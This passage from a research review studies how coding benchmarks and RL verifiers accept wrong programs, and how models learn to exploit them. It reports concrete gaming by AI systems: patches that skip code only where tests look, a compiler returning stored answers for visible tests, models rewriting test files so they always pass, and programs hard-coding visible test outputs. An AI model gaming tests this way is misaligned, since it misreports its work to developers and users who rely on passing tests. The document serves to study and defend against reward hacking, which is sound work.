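Repairs to real software are harder to test in this way. SWE-bench, the best-known collection of such tasks, takes bug reports from open-source Python projects and uses the tests developers wrote alongside each fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers screened. Each task comes with a gold patch, the fix the project adopted. Differential testing runs the gold patch and a submission on the same new inputs and compares the results.

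Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, applied it to passing patches from three coding tools. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original fix changed. When they ran all of the developers' existing tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests designed to expose differences between each submission and the gold patch, and 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the gold patch on at least one. In one case, a geometry library wrongly rejected points as having imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The submission fixed this by skipping the check in that case, so the library then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

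A difference in behavior is not always a fault. For example, the median program above crashes on an empty list, but a submission that returns nothing is no worse if the prompt does not mention empty lists. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and were certain that 28.6% were incorrect. They estimate that 11% of all passing patches are incorrect.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, express the problem with sets of behaviours. Let B(T) be the behaviours that the tests check, B(P) those that the prompt requires and B(G) those of the gold patch. If the task is well formed, then

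B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

and the coverage gap is the part of B(P) that lies outside B(T). Tests written from the gold patch alone can stray outside B(P) and penalise a submission for a harmless choice. Tests written from the prompt alone may expect the wrong answer. TestJack therefore uses both. A model splits the prompt into separate requirements, looks for any that a particular submission may violate, and writes a test for each suspicion. The test counts only if the gold patch passes it and the submission fails it. A second model then decides, from the prompt alone, whether the test asks for something the task required.

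Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 passing submissions from leading models on five benchmarks and rejected 34.4% of them. The rejection rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on SkillsBench, 29% on SWE-bench Pro (a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified), 44% on DeepSWE and 54% on SWE-Marathon, which had only 28 submissions available. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon use tests written from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of inherited ones. DeepSWE supplies most of the submissions, so it largely determines the overall rate.

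Tests added in advance found far less. On three of the benchmarks, Yao and colleagues also ran SWE-ABS, which strengthens a task's tests before anyone submits a solution. It caught about 10% of the submissions that TestJack had rejected. They say this is because many faults depend on how a particular program works, so a test writer who has not seen the program has to guess where it will go wrong. This seriously limits the approach in training, where developers usually finalize the tests before the model's first attempt.

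### Deliberate attack

The methods so far examine programs written to solve the task. Another method is to have an attacker try to pass the tests without solving the task, which shows what the tests would allow. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the astropy and django projects. The attacker was a language model that saw the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the gold patch, and could propose up to three patches per task.

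A patch that passes the tests might be a correct fix, so Rajan compared each one with the gold patch. Rajan first discarded patches whose text matched the gold patch. For the rest, a model wrote a script that ran the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and noted which of those inputs the bug report described. A task counted as hackable if its tests accepted a patch that gave a different result from the gold patch on any input.

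With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the same instructions, an average of 57.8% were hackable over three runs. One patch applied a change everywhere except inside the two test functions that would have detected it. Another set the right security variables only for the file names that appeared in the test.

These rates depend on what counts as wrong. If only inputs described in the bug report count, the rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8%. They also depend on what the attacker is shown. Without the excerpt from the gold patch, which a model in training would not see either, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 32% of the tasks. Of its passing "exploits", 31% were the gold patch itself, either because the model had memorized the fix or because the shortest way to pass the tests was to fix the bug. An audit that counted every passing patch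 as an exploit would have mistaken these correct fixes for evidence of flaws in the tests.

Rajan also checked whether ordinary submissions benefit from weak tests. Across 134 public SWE-bench entries, the pass rate on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 hacked in its first run was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of this gap arises because an attacker can hack only tasks it can pass at all. After allowing for that and pooling the three attacker runs, a modest difference remained (p = 0.014).

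An attack shows only what is possible. To see what models do when nobody asks them to cheat, Rajan examined data that developers had used for training. The SWE-smith project released 5,016 records of an agent's work, called trajectories, each kept because its patch passed the tests, and used them to fine-tune a coding model. Rajan excluded patches identical to the gold fix, took one of the remaining trajectories per task in 12 projects, and obtained a clear result for 873.

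| Outcome among the 873 trajectories | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behaves differently from the gold fix on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on a case that the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged to be a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Of the 169 trained patches that differed from the gold fix on a described case, a model classified 91 as harmless, often because they differed only in ordering or formatting, and left 18 undecided. Two models both classified 56 fixes as wrong, and at least one classified 92 as wrong, so the rate of wrong fixes is between 6.4% and 10.5%, depending on whether both models must agree. No person labelled any of these cases. The wrong fixes included a login service that no longer checked for a secure connection, and a program that checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a stored table. In some of the harmless cases, the trained patch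 followed the written issue more closely than the gold fix did.

The same method gave 5.4% for a second training set, from R2E-Gym, and 2.3% for a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. These percentages are much lower than the attack rates, as one would expect if most attempts are honest. The next section describes how even a few such examples affect a model.

Repairing the tests was harder than finding the holes. Rajan had a language model write tests to block the exploits and first ran each one on the gold patch, the known correct fix. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) wrongly rejected it. Faults included wrong import paths and assertions that contradicted the function's documentation. Using another model to judge whether a test worked, instead of running it, was unreliable. In 61 cases that execution could check, the model judged that a test blocked an exploit, and it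 was right in only 31. In the run without the gold-patch check, it rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A later version of the process, with execution checks at every step, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-smith data.

### Fuzzing the verifier

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Fuzzing tests for them by feeding the verifier many altered answers whose correctness is already known. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, built verifiers with realistic mistakes and compared them with stricter versions on the same cases. For example, a mathematics checker that took the first number it found as the answer accepted a response that mentioned the right number early and then gave a different final answer.

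The faulty mathematics checker accepted 83% of wrong answers, the faulty code checker 56%, and the faulty checker for structured commands to software tools 87%. The strict versions accepted none. Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't measure how common such bugs are. For mathematics, the most effective repair was requiring a marked final answer, which alone reduced wrong acceptances from 100 to 28 out of 120.

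Ray also tested existing software. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 answers that Ray's rules counted as wrong, all of which mentioned the right value without marking it as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60. Both accepted all 40 correct answers, but the stricter checker could read fewer answer formats and might reject correct answers in formats that the set did not include. A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty tool commands only because it could not parse any of them. A low rate of wrong acceptances therefore means little unless one also knows how many correct answers the verifier accepts.

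Rajan used a related technique on a benchmark of scientific tasks. A program took the reference solution's output, spoiled it in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and submitted it for grading. Five of 40 graders accepted a spoiled output they should have rejected. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a file with the locations missing. An AI attacker with up to an hour per task had tried four of these five tasks and passed none. The attacker was looking for a way to score without doing the work, while the spoiled outputs revealed fields that the grader never read.

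### Hidden tests that combine features

For large programs, someone can write a second suite and keep it from the model. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this for 30 tasks, from a reader for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). A coding agent gets a written specification and a visible suite, and revises its program repeatedly to pass more of the visible tests. The gap for a finished program *c* is

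Δ(c) = s_val(c) − s_test(c)

where s_val is the share of visible tests that it passes and s_test the share of hidden ones.

The visible tests exercise one feature at a time and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test might do both in one query. The hidden tests check only what the specification already requires, and a reference program passes both suites. On average, a task has 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones.

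Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores varied widely. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because each type of query had its own code and the parts did not share the information that a combined query needs. The most extreme case was a C compiler that, instead of compiling programs, looked up their results in a 2,900-line table. The agent had filled the table with the expected output of each visible test program, which it had worked out in advance. This version scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the hidden ones, but the search procedure chose the table because its visible score was higher.

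The gap was larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. However, length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that, as programs grow, the number of possible interactions between features increases much faster than the number of tests of single features.

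The researchers' name for Δ, the "reward hacking gap", is too strong. Hidden tests that combine features are also harder, so an agent doing its best will often do worse on them. Deliberate exploits were rare by the researchers' own classification, and weaker models had larger gaps. After the researchers moved some combined tests into the visible suite, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database but rose by 25 points for the C compiler. A program that fails every test in both suites has no gap, so a zero gap doesn't show that the code is good.

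A hidden test suite can find only the problems its writers thought to test for. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The compiler was tested against a respected suite of more than 900 C programs and passed every test. On SpecBench, it scored 98% on the visible tests and 83% on the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that calls a two-argument function with three arguments. The original suite contained only valid programs. SpecBench exposed this gap because it included 61 tests with invalid programs.

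### Tests that reject correct work

Each added test can also reject a correct program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

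The most common problem, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was that the tests accepted only a particular implementation. In a task from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behavior that the description did not mention. One task from the mathematics library sympy describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. OpenAI chose tasks that its model found hard, so the 59.4% rate of flawed tasks does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

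OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because their tests are too weak. Engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the tasks, while AI agents supervised by a researcher put the figure at 4.1%. The maintainers later spent 404 hours repairing or retiring 480 tasks. When Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired version, the tests for 23 of them still accepted a wrong patch.

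Running new tests on the gold patch caught most of the bad ones in Rajan's audit, but it cannot catch the pylint problem, because the gold patch contains get_annotation and therefore passes. Exposing such a test requires a second correct solution that works differently. Few tasks come with one, which helps explain why engineers found these faults only by reading the tasks.

### What a measured gap means

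DeepSWE shows how far the answer depends on the method, because several of these studies used it.

| Method | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests added in advance with SWE-ABS (Yao and colleagues) | 2,848 passing submissions | Rejected 8.6% |
| Tests written for each submission (Yao and colleagues) | The same submissions | Rejected 43.5% |
| Tests written for a sample of submissions and run on all of them (Yao and colleagues) | The same submissions | Rejected 64.0% |
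| Comparison with the reference solution (Rajan) | 1,344 passing submissions | 40.3% differed on a stated requirement |
| The same comparison, followed by three model reviews (Rajan) | The same 1,344 submissions | 0.9% confirmed wrong |
| One-shot attacks (Rajan) | 112 tasks | 8.0% accepted a wrong patch |

The two research groups examined different submissions, but that is unlikely to explain the difference between 43.5% and 0.9%. Before the model reviews, Rajan's figure was 40.3%, close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Both groups found that passing programs often differ from the reference on something the task mentions, and they seem to disagree mainly about how many of those differences are errors. Rajan's strict review confirmed errors only among the 47 cases that two other models had already called wrong, and it left 15 of them undecided, so 0.9% is a lower bound. The 64% is probably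 too high. Yao and colleagues trace much of the disagreement between their two methods to vague prompts, where a test that is fair to one submission may be unfair to another based on a different reading of the prompt.

The measured gap therefore depends on the tests, the searcher and the rule for calling something wrong. Better searchers find more, as the move from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 5.5 showed, so a count of confirmed exploits is only a minimum. A count of differences from a gold patch can be too high, because some differences are harmless.

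In training, a gap in the tests matters when the policy finds it. Attack rates show which wrong programs the tests would reward if the policy produced them. An audit of passing outputs estimates *q*, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, but only for the model that wrote them. The policy changes during training and produces far more attempts than an auditor reads. If one attempt in 10,000 contains a certain exploit, an auditor who reads 300 attempts has about a 3% chance of seeing it. A run of 1,000 steps with 512 attempts each would produce it about 51 times even if training never made it more common, and the verifier would reward it each time. Auditors can catch more of these exploits by sampling the policy's passing outputs throughout the run, and can write new tests for what they find.

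## What do models learn from tests that accept wrong programs?

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time a model writes it, so training reinforces that program as strongly as a correct one. The harm varies widely between experiments. Some models trained on weak tests ended up about as good as models trained on much stronger tests, while others learned to pass nearly every time with outputs that were almost all wrong. The harm seems to depend mostly on whether one wrong solution earns the reward on a single task or on many.

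### Random and persistent errors

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct program and 20% of the wrong ones. If its errors are random, each wrong program has a 20% chance of passing each time it appears. Its average reward is 0.2, compared with 1 for a correct program, so over many attempts training still favours correct programs. If the errors are persistent, the same 20% of wrong programs pass every time. They earn the same average reward as correct programs, so further attempts can't distinguish the two.

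For random errors, let ρ₊ be the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong output and ρ₋ the chance that it rejects a correct one. The average reward is then ρ₊ for wrong outputs and 1 − ρ₋ for correct ones, and the difference is

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies this case by randomly flipping rewards while a small Qwen model trains on about 10,000 programming problems. As Gupta and Joshi summarise its theory, learning slows proportionally as *J* falls towards zero, stops when *J* is zero, and reverses when *J* is negative.

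Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, with a different kind of random error. Each time a prompt came up, they reversed every test result for all attempts at it with probability *p*. A reversal changes the sign of every advantage, so the average advantage is (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one. At *p* = 20%, training still pushes in the right direction on average, with 60% of its normal strength.

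The results are consistent with this. At every error rate up to 20%, the average score on held-out problems was within 1 point of the score after error-free training, and at 30% it was about 2 points lower. These estimates are uncertain, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. Errors drawn separately for each attempt appeared to lower scores more, by around 4 points at a rate of 10%, although Plesner and colleagues ran few repetitions.

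They point out that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots. Another of their runs may show the effect of such blind spots. A 4-billion-parameter language model judged the programs instead of tests, and the reward it gave kept rising while the real score fell. The best score in that run was 0.70, compared with 0.87 with a larger judge and 0.90 with real tests.

### An experiment with naturally weak tests

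In an audit of training tasks, Rajan called for a direct comparison between models trained on weak tests and models trained on repaired ones, with equal computing power. Zhang (2026) ran one in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, and registered the main measures and thresholds before collecting the data.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO in two groups of runs, using the same 250 MBPP tasks, 400 steps and five random seeds for each group. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about 3 per task. The other was rewarded instead for passing only the tests that the MBPP+ project had added, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored both groups with added tests on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

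The models trained on the added tests did better than those trained on the original tests by 0.20 percentage points. The upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point difference that Zhang had set in advance as the most that would count as harmless. During training, though, the original tests overstated performance, giving an average reward 8.37 points higher than the added tests did.

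A false positive here is an attempt that passed the original tests and failed the added ones. The five runs on the original tests produced 2,821 of them, about 15% of all rewarded attempts. Some were correct programs that the added tests rejected by mistake, so Zhang classified every false positive under written rules. Zhang found that 47.57% were actually wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The others failed because of faulty added tests, invalid inputs, differences of convention or time limits. The share of wrong programs was 69% under the first version of the rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the added tests.

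A small audit before training predicted which tasks would have more false positives. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the added ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false positives during training. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 test suites.

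The share of rewarded attempts that were false positives barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. Zhang concludes that the tests mostly selected errors the model already made, and did not teach it new ones. Samples from untrained models support this. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as among the trained models'. The wrong programs looked like honest attempts with bugs, and showed no sign of deliberate cheating.

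Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, gave similar results for the audit and the share of wrong programs. New 800-step runs with these models again showed no growth in false positives, although the Llama test would probably have missed a four-point rise.

### How much the small difference proves

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary gaps in tests do not quickly ruin a small model on short tasks. However, it had limited room to show damage, because training on either set of tests raised the score on held-out MBPP tasks by only 2.3 to 2.9 points. The 1.5-point margin is more than half of that gain.

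Each wrong program also had few chances to earn a reward. The 2,821 false positives were 8.82% of all attempts, so there were about 32,000 attempts over the five runs, or 16 per step. Each step covered two tasks with eight attempts each, so a given task came up only about three times in a run. Even in the 800-step runs, that would have been about six times. A wrong program that works on one task cannot become much more likely after so few updates.

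The runs had no KL penalty, so that cannot explain the stability. But the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were a few lines long. In SpecBench, the benchmark of large programs, the gap between visible and hidden tests was wider for longer programs.

### Errors that ruin a model

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added persistent errors to a verifier on purpose. Their models solved sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always compute the true answer. A small Qwen model that started at about 20% correct gave these results after 500 steps:

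| Error added to the verifier | Correct answers after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% |

The two keywords had such different effects because the model learned a different habit with each one. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution. A model rewarded for "python" wrote a program for the sum, which it had no way to run, and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues describe the difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing the keyword would have under a perfect verifier. It plays the same role as the covariance between a trait and the reward, but uses true correctness instead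 of the reward.

They then trained about 60 models, each with a verifier that always accepted outputs containing a different three-word phrase. Phrases that were common at the start and associated with wrong answers tended to destroy performance, while phrases associated with right answers only limited it. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers usually disappeared. For example, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of the untrained model's outputs, and the model rewarded for it ended up with only 2% of its answers correct. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of outputs, and the model rewarded for it reached 89%.

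An exploit also has to be reliable for models to learn it. When "python" earned the undeserved reward only half the time, the models did not adopt it, probably because correct arithmetic came to earn more reward. The overall error rate can therefore be a poor guide to how much harm a checker does. A rule that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low did less harm than one that accepted errors in only one direction, even though the one-sided rule accepted fewer wrong answers.

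### One exploit for every task

These errors were artificial, but models can find similar exploits in more realistic settings. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) presents an arithmetic puzzle as a small software project, in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. One file contains the puzzle and another contains the test, and the model can edit both. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. The researchers separately checked whether the model had solved the original puzzle, but did not use the result in training.

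Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on about 15,600 solutions that OpenAI's o4-mini had written and that had passed the test. About 1.2% of these were cheats, because o4-mini sometimes cheated when it could not solve a puzzle, and the test accepted those solutions.

After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. Reinforcement learning then raised the cheating rate of two of them, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to peaks of 80% to 90%, and to over 96% in the final evaluation, while their rate of real solutions fell. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated after the same training. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles. Self-training is at particular risk because it normally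 keeps whatever the verifier accepts.

A similar problem has appeared in models that write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics processors. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined two published models specialised for Triton, a language for writing kernels. Both produced more invalid programs than the general models they came from. A typical invalid program contains a dummy kernel and leaves the real calculation to a ready-made library function. Its output is correct, so it passes a test that only compares outputs, and the same trick works for many different kernels. One of the two models had only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning is not the only possible cause.

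### When the share of accepted errors grows

Moya and colleagues give an exact condition for growth. Sort the outputs into correct ones (*G*), accepted errors (*H*) and rejected ones (*N*). For each group, let *s* be the gradient of its log-probability, which is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters makes that group more likely fastest. If *q* is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, then *q* grows exactly when

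(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative, and it grows with *q* because common errors contribute more to the update. The first term can have either sign. It is negative when changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour correct outputs over accepted errors. In that case, learning the task suppresses the accepted errors, unless they are already common enough for the second term to outweigh the first.

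In their simulations, the change in correctness during training depended on the share of accepted outputs that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The verifier's reward rose in all three cases.

They also trained a small language model to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was right in those two digits but wrong earlier in the sequence, so copying the hint always passed. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of correct answers and copied hints, along with some rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, and 2.2% were correct. When the researchers checked whether a random quarter of the accepted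 answers were actually correct and used the results to adjust each update, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

### What separates harmless gaps from harmful ones

How common false positives or cheating were at the start does not by itself explain why these experiments differ. False positives stayed at about 15% of rewarded attempts throughout Zhang's runs, while cheating in Countdown-Code started at 1.2% of the fine-tuning data and became the dominant behavior.

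The number of tasks on which a wrong solution works explains this better. One of Zhang's wrong programs could earn a reward on only one task, which came up about three times. Rewriting the test file could earn a reward on any of some 4,000 puzzles in each of five passes through the data, or about 20,000 opportunities, and each success strengthened the same habit.

Li and colleagues propose this explanation for the conflict between the two studies based on their multiplication model, in which wrong answers spread when they were accepted on many problems and became rarer when they were accepted on few. They present it as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured how widely problems share errors in either study. Zhang's result fits it imperfectly, since false positives held steady instead of declining, perhaps because each task was visited only a few times.

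Their model also shows why counting errors is a poor way to decide which tests to fix. They had the verifier accept one wrong answer on every problem and a second wrong answer that differed from problem to problem, then compared two repairs that removed equally many accepted errors. Removing the shared answer left the model 98.7% accurate, while removing the problem-specific ones left it 90.9% accurate. At a higher learning rate the gap was 38 points. The verifier's reward was above 97% in every case, so it would not have revealed the difference. A KL penalty was not a reliable defence either. With isolated errors, a strong penalty lowered accuracy from 98% to 82% because it stopped training from removing errors the model made at the start.

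Longer training gives a model more time to find a rare exploit, but it does not increase every kind of error. Doubling the number of steps changed little in Zhang's experiment, while the fine-tuned models in Countdown-Code began cheating within 100 steps.

Greater capability can probably either reduce or increase cheating. A stronger model makes fewer ordinary mistakes, and it gains little from cheating when its honest work nearly always passes. But it can also find exploits that a weaker model would never produce, as Rajan's newer attacker did. Egashira and colleagues found that a faulty rule had no effect on one small model because the model never wrote "python" in training. Size alone does not determine whether a model learns an exploit, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted one that Qwen models of about the same size adopted. When Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with a 32-billion-parameter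 model, they saw the same pattern as in the smaller ones.

The evidence is thinnest for agents trained on long tasks, the systems people most want to know about. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and none of the 46 examined how verifier errors affect the training of such agents. These agents can often change the files and tools around them, so they have more opportunities to find an exploit that works everywhere.

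### Correctness on untested inputs

A few tests can be enough to train a model to write programs that work in general. In Zhang's experiment, training with about 3 tests per task worked nearly as well as training with 105. This makes sense if the general solution is usually the model's most likely way to pass. Three tests are far too few to prove that a program is right, but a small model writing a short function rarely passes them with one that works only on those three. The extra tests mainly gave a more accurate measure of progress. Developers relying on the training reward would have overestimated the model by more than 8 points, so it is worth measuring the model on other tasks with better tests.

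A model that has learned a shortcut can stop writing programs that work in general, even on tasks where it never practised the shortcut. Khalifa and colleagues gave three of the models trained on Countdown-Code ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, with up to three tests visible and the rest hidden. The models could no longer rewrite the tests, but many of their programs contained the answers to the visible ones and worked only on those inputs. For one 7-billion-parameter coding model, the share of such programs among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% to 41%. Another language model labelled the programs, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with human labels. The models had learned something broader than how to rewrite tests.

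## Does code that passes its tests stay readable, small and free of side effects?

A bug fix can be correct for every input and still replace a page of working code, so a reviewer has to read the whole page again. An agent can finish its task but overwrite a colleague's file along the way. More tests of the returned values would catch neither problem. Most of the evidence on such problems concerns edit size rather than readability or side effects, because a program can easily count the lines or tokens that a fix changes.

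### Bug fixing under different rewards

Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to fix Python programs that people submitted to programming contests. They trained it on 22,000 examples and evaluated it on 500 from different problems. Each example had a problem description, a buggy program, unit tests and a fix written by a person. They instructed the model to correct the code and not to rewrite everything from scratch. To measure edit size, they aligned each fix with the buggy program and counted the inserted and deleted tokens.

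They trained the same model in four ways:

| Training signal | Correct fixes | Size of edits |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the human fixes | Little improvement | Small |
| Passing the tests | About as many as with the combined signal | Very large, often a new program |
| Resemblance to human fixes | No improvement | Small |
| Passing the tests, multiplied by resemblance to human fixes | Up from 50% to 65% | Close to human fixes |

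The model rewarded only for passing tests wrote new programs despite the instruction. The model trained to imitate examples kept its edits small but often failed to fix the bug. Damani and colleagues suggest that edit style is easier to imitate than correctness because every example shows the style directly but correctness only implicitly.

In one of the paper's examples, the buggy program stored the result of Python's sort method, which sorts a list in place and returns nothing. It also used ^ for powers, but in Python that symbol means bitwise XOR. The imitating model corrected the symbol but left the sorting bug in place. The model trained only on tests wrote a new program with a different method, which was also wrong. The model trained on the combined signal fixed both bugs and kept the program's structure.

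The combined reward is

R = pass × D

where *pass* is 1 if the fix passes every test and 0 otherwise. *D* is a number between 0 and 1 from a discriminator, a second network that learns, during the same run, to tell human fixes from the model's passing ones. The best possible discriminator gives

D = h / (h + m)

where *h* is how common a type of fix is among human fixes and *m* how common it is among the model's. Suppose that 5% of human fixes and 45% of the model's are full rewrites. A passing rewrite then earns 0.05/0.50, or 0.10, and a passing small patch earns 0.95/1.50, or 0.63. Training favours small patches until the model rewrites as rarely as people do, when both types earn 0.5. A fix that fails the tests earns nothing, however human it looks.

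The test-only and combined runs had the same starting model, data, tests and training algorithm, so the difference in reward explains the difference in edit size. The two models were about equally accurate, so passing the tests did not require rewriting programs. Contest programs are short, though, and a model can replace one far more easily than it can replace a module in a large project.

The bug-fixing runs did not use a KL penalty, which might have restrained the rewriting. Damani and colleagues tried the penalty on two other tasks, where it helped little. On Countdown-Code, the arithmetic puzzle whose test the model can edit, the cheating rate stayed above 96% at every weight they tried, up to 0.01. This is not surprising, because at weights this small a habit can spread while lowering the reward only slightly. The combined reward brought cheating down to 1% and raised the share of real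 solutions from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the example solutions were cheats.

The other task was story writing, where the reward was a language model's preference between the generated story and a human one. After training on that reward alone, more than half of the stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of the human ones. The combined reward raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22% and kept the mix of tones and styles closer to the human mix. A stronger KL penalty also kept the stories closer to human writing, but it limited how much their quality improved.

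### Edit size before and after training

Finding out whether test-only training makes edits larger requires comparing a model before and after training. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two Qwen coding models, in Python and in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The reward depended only on whether the repair was correct. The paper counts all correct fixes, and separately those that changed no more lines than the reference fix.

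| Model and language | Correct fixes, before and after | Correct and no larger than the reference, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% |
| 7 billion, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% |
| 3 billion, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% |
| 7 billion, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% |

In the last three rows, the models stopped making small fixes that they used to make. Success on harder bugs, which need longer fixes, cannot explain this, because the right-hand column gives percentages of all attempts, and extra successes could not have lowered them. In the first row, small fixes held steady and nearly all the new successes were larger, which alone would not show that training enlarged any particular fix.

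Training on Python alone also made the 7-billion-parameter model more likely to rewrite Verilog code, while making it worse at fixing that code. Its correct fixes in Verilog fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its small correct fixes fell from 36.4% to 10.9%.

Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, found a less uniform pattern. They trained three newer Qwen models on 5,274 short programs, each with a bug on a single line, and rewarded them for passing the tests. During the run with the smallest model, the average edit on training tasks grew from 3.9 lines to 8.3. On programs that the models had not trained on, the results were mixed:

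| Measure, before and after test-only training | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that pass | 36.5% → 55.1% | 41.2% → 63.9% | 72.9% → 76.3% |
| Lines edited, on average | 15.3 → 13.8 | 13.7 → 11.9 | 7.4 → 7.9 |
| Edit precision | 35.8% → 30.0% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 49.8% → 43.2% |
| Correct programs left unchanged | 30.6% → 19.3% | 36.6% → 30.7% | 31.1% → 26.9% |
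| Correct programs broken | 19.3% → 17.8% | 18.7% → 11.4% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

Edit precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed. To compute it, the researchers put the model's version of a repair into the reference program and run the tests to find the smallest part of the edit that still fixes the fault. Precision fell at all three sizes, even though learning to fix more bugs would be expected to raise it, since an edit that fixes nothing has a precision of zero.

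According to the paper's summary, test-only training teaches models to edit more. The held-out line counts support this only for the largest model, and only slightly. The fall in precision is better evidence of unnecessary editing, because the average line count can drop when a few enormous rewrites disappear, even if ordinary fixes include more unnecessary lines.

Training on tests alone reduced excess editing in one comparison on real software. Zhan and colleagues ran the 27-billion-parameter models on SWE-bench Verified and compared the patches that resolved an issue with the developers' own. The starting model changed 62% more lines than the developers did, and the trained model changed 47% more. On a separate set of multi-line and project-level bugs, however, the same training lowered edit precision by nine percentage points.

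### Editing code that has no bug

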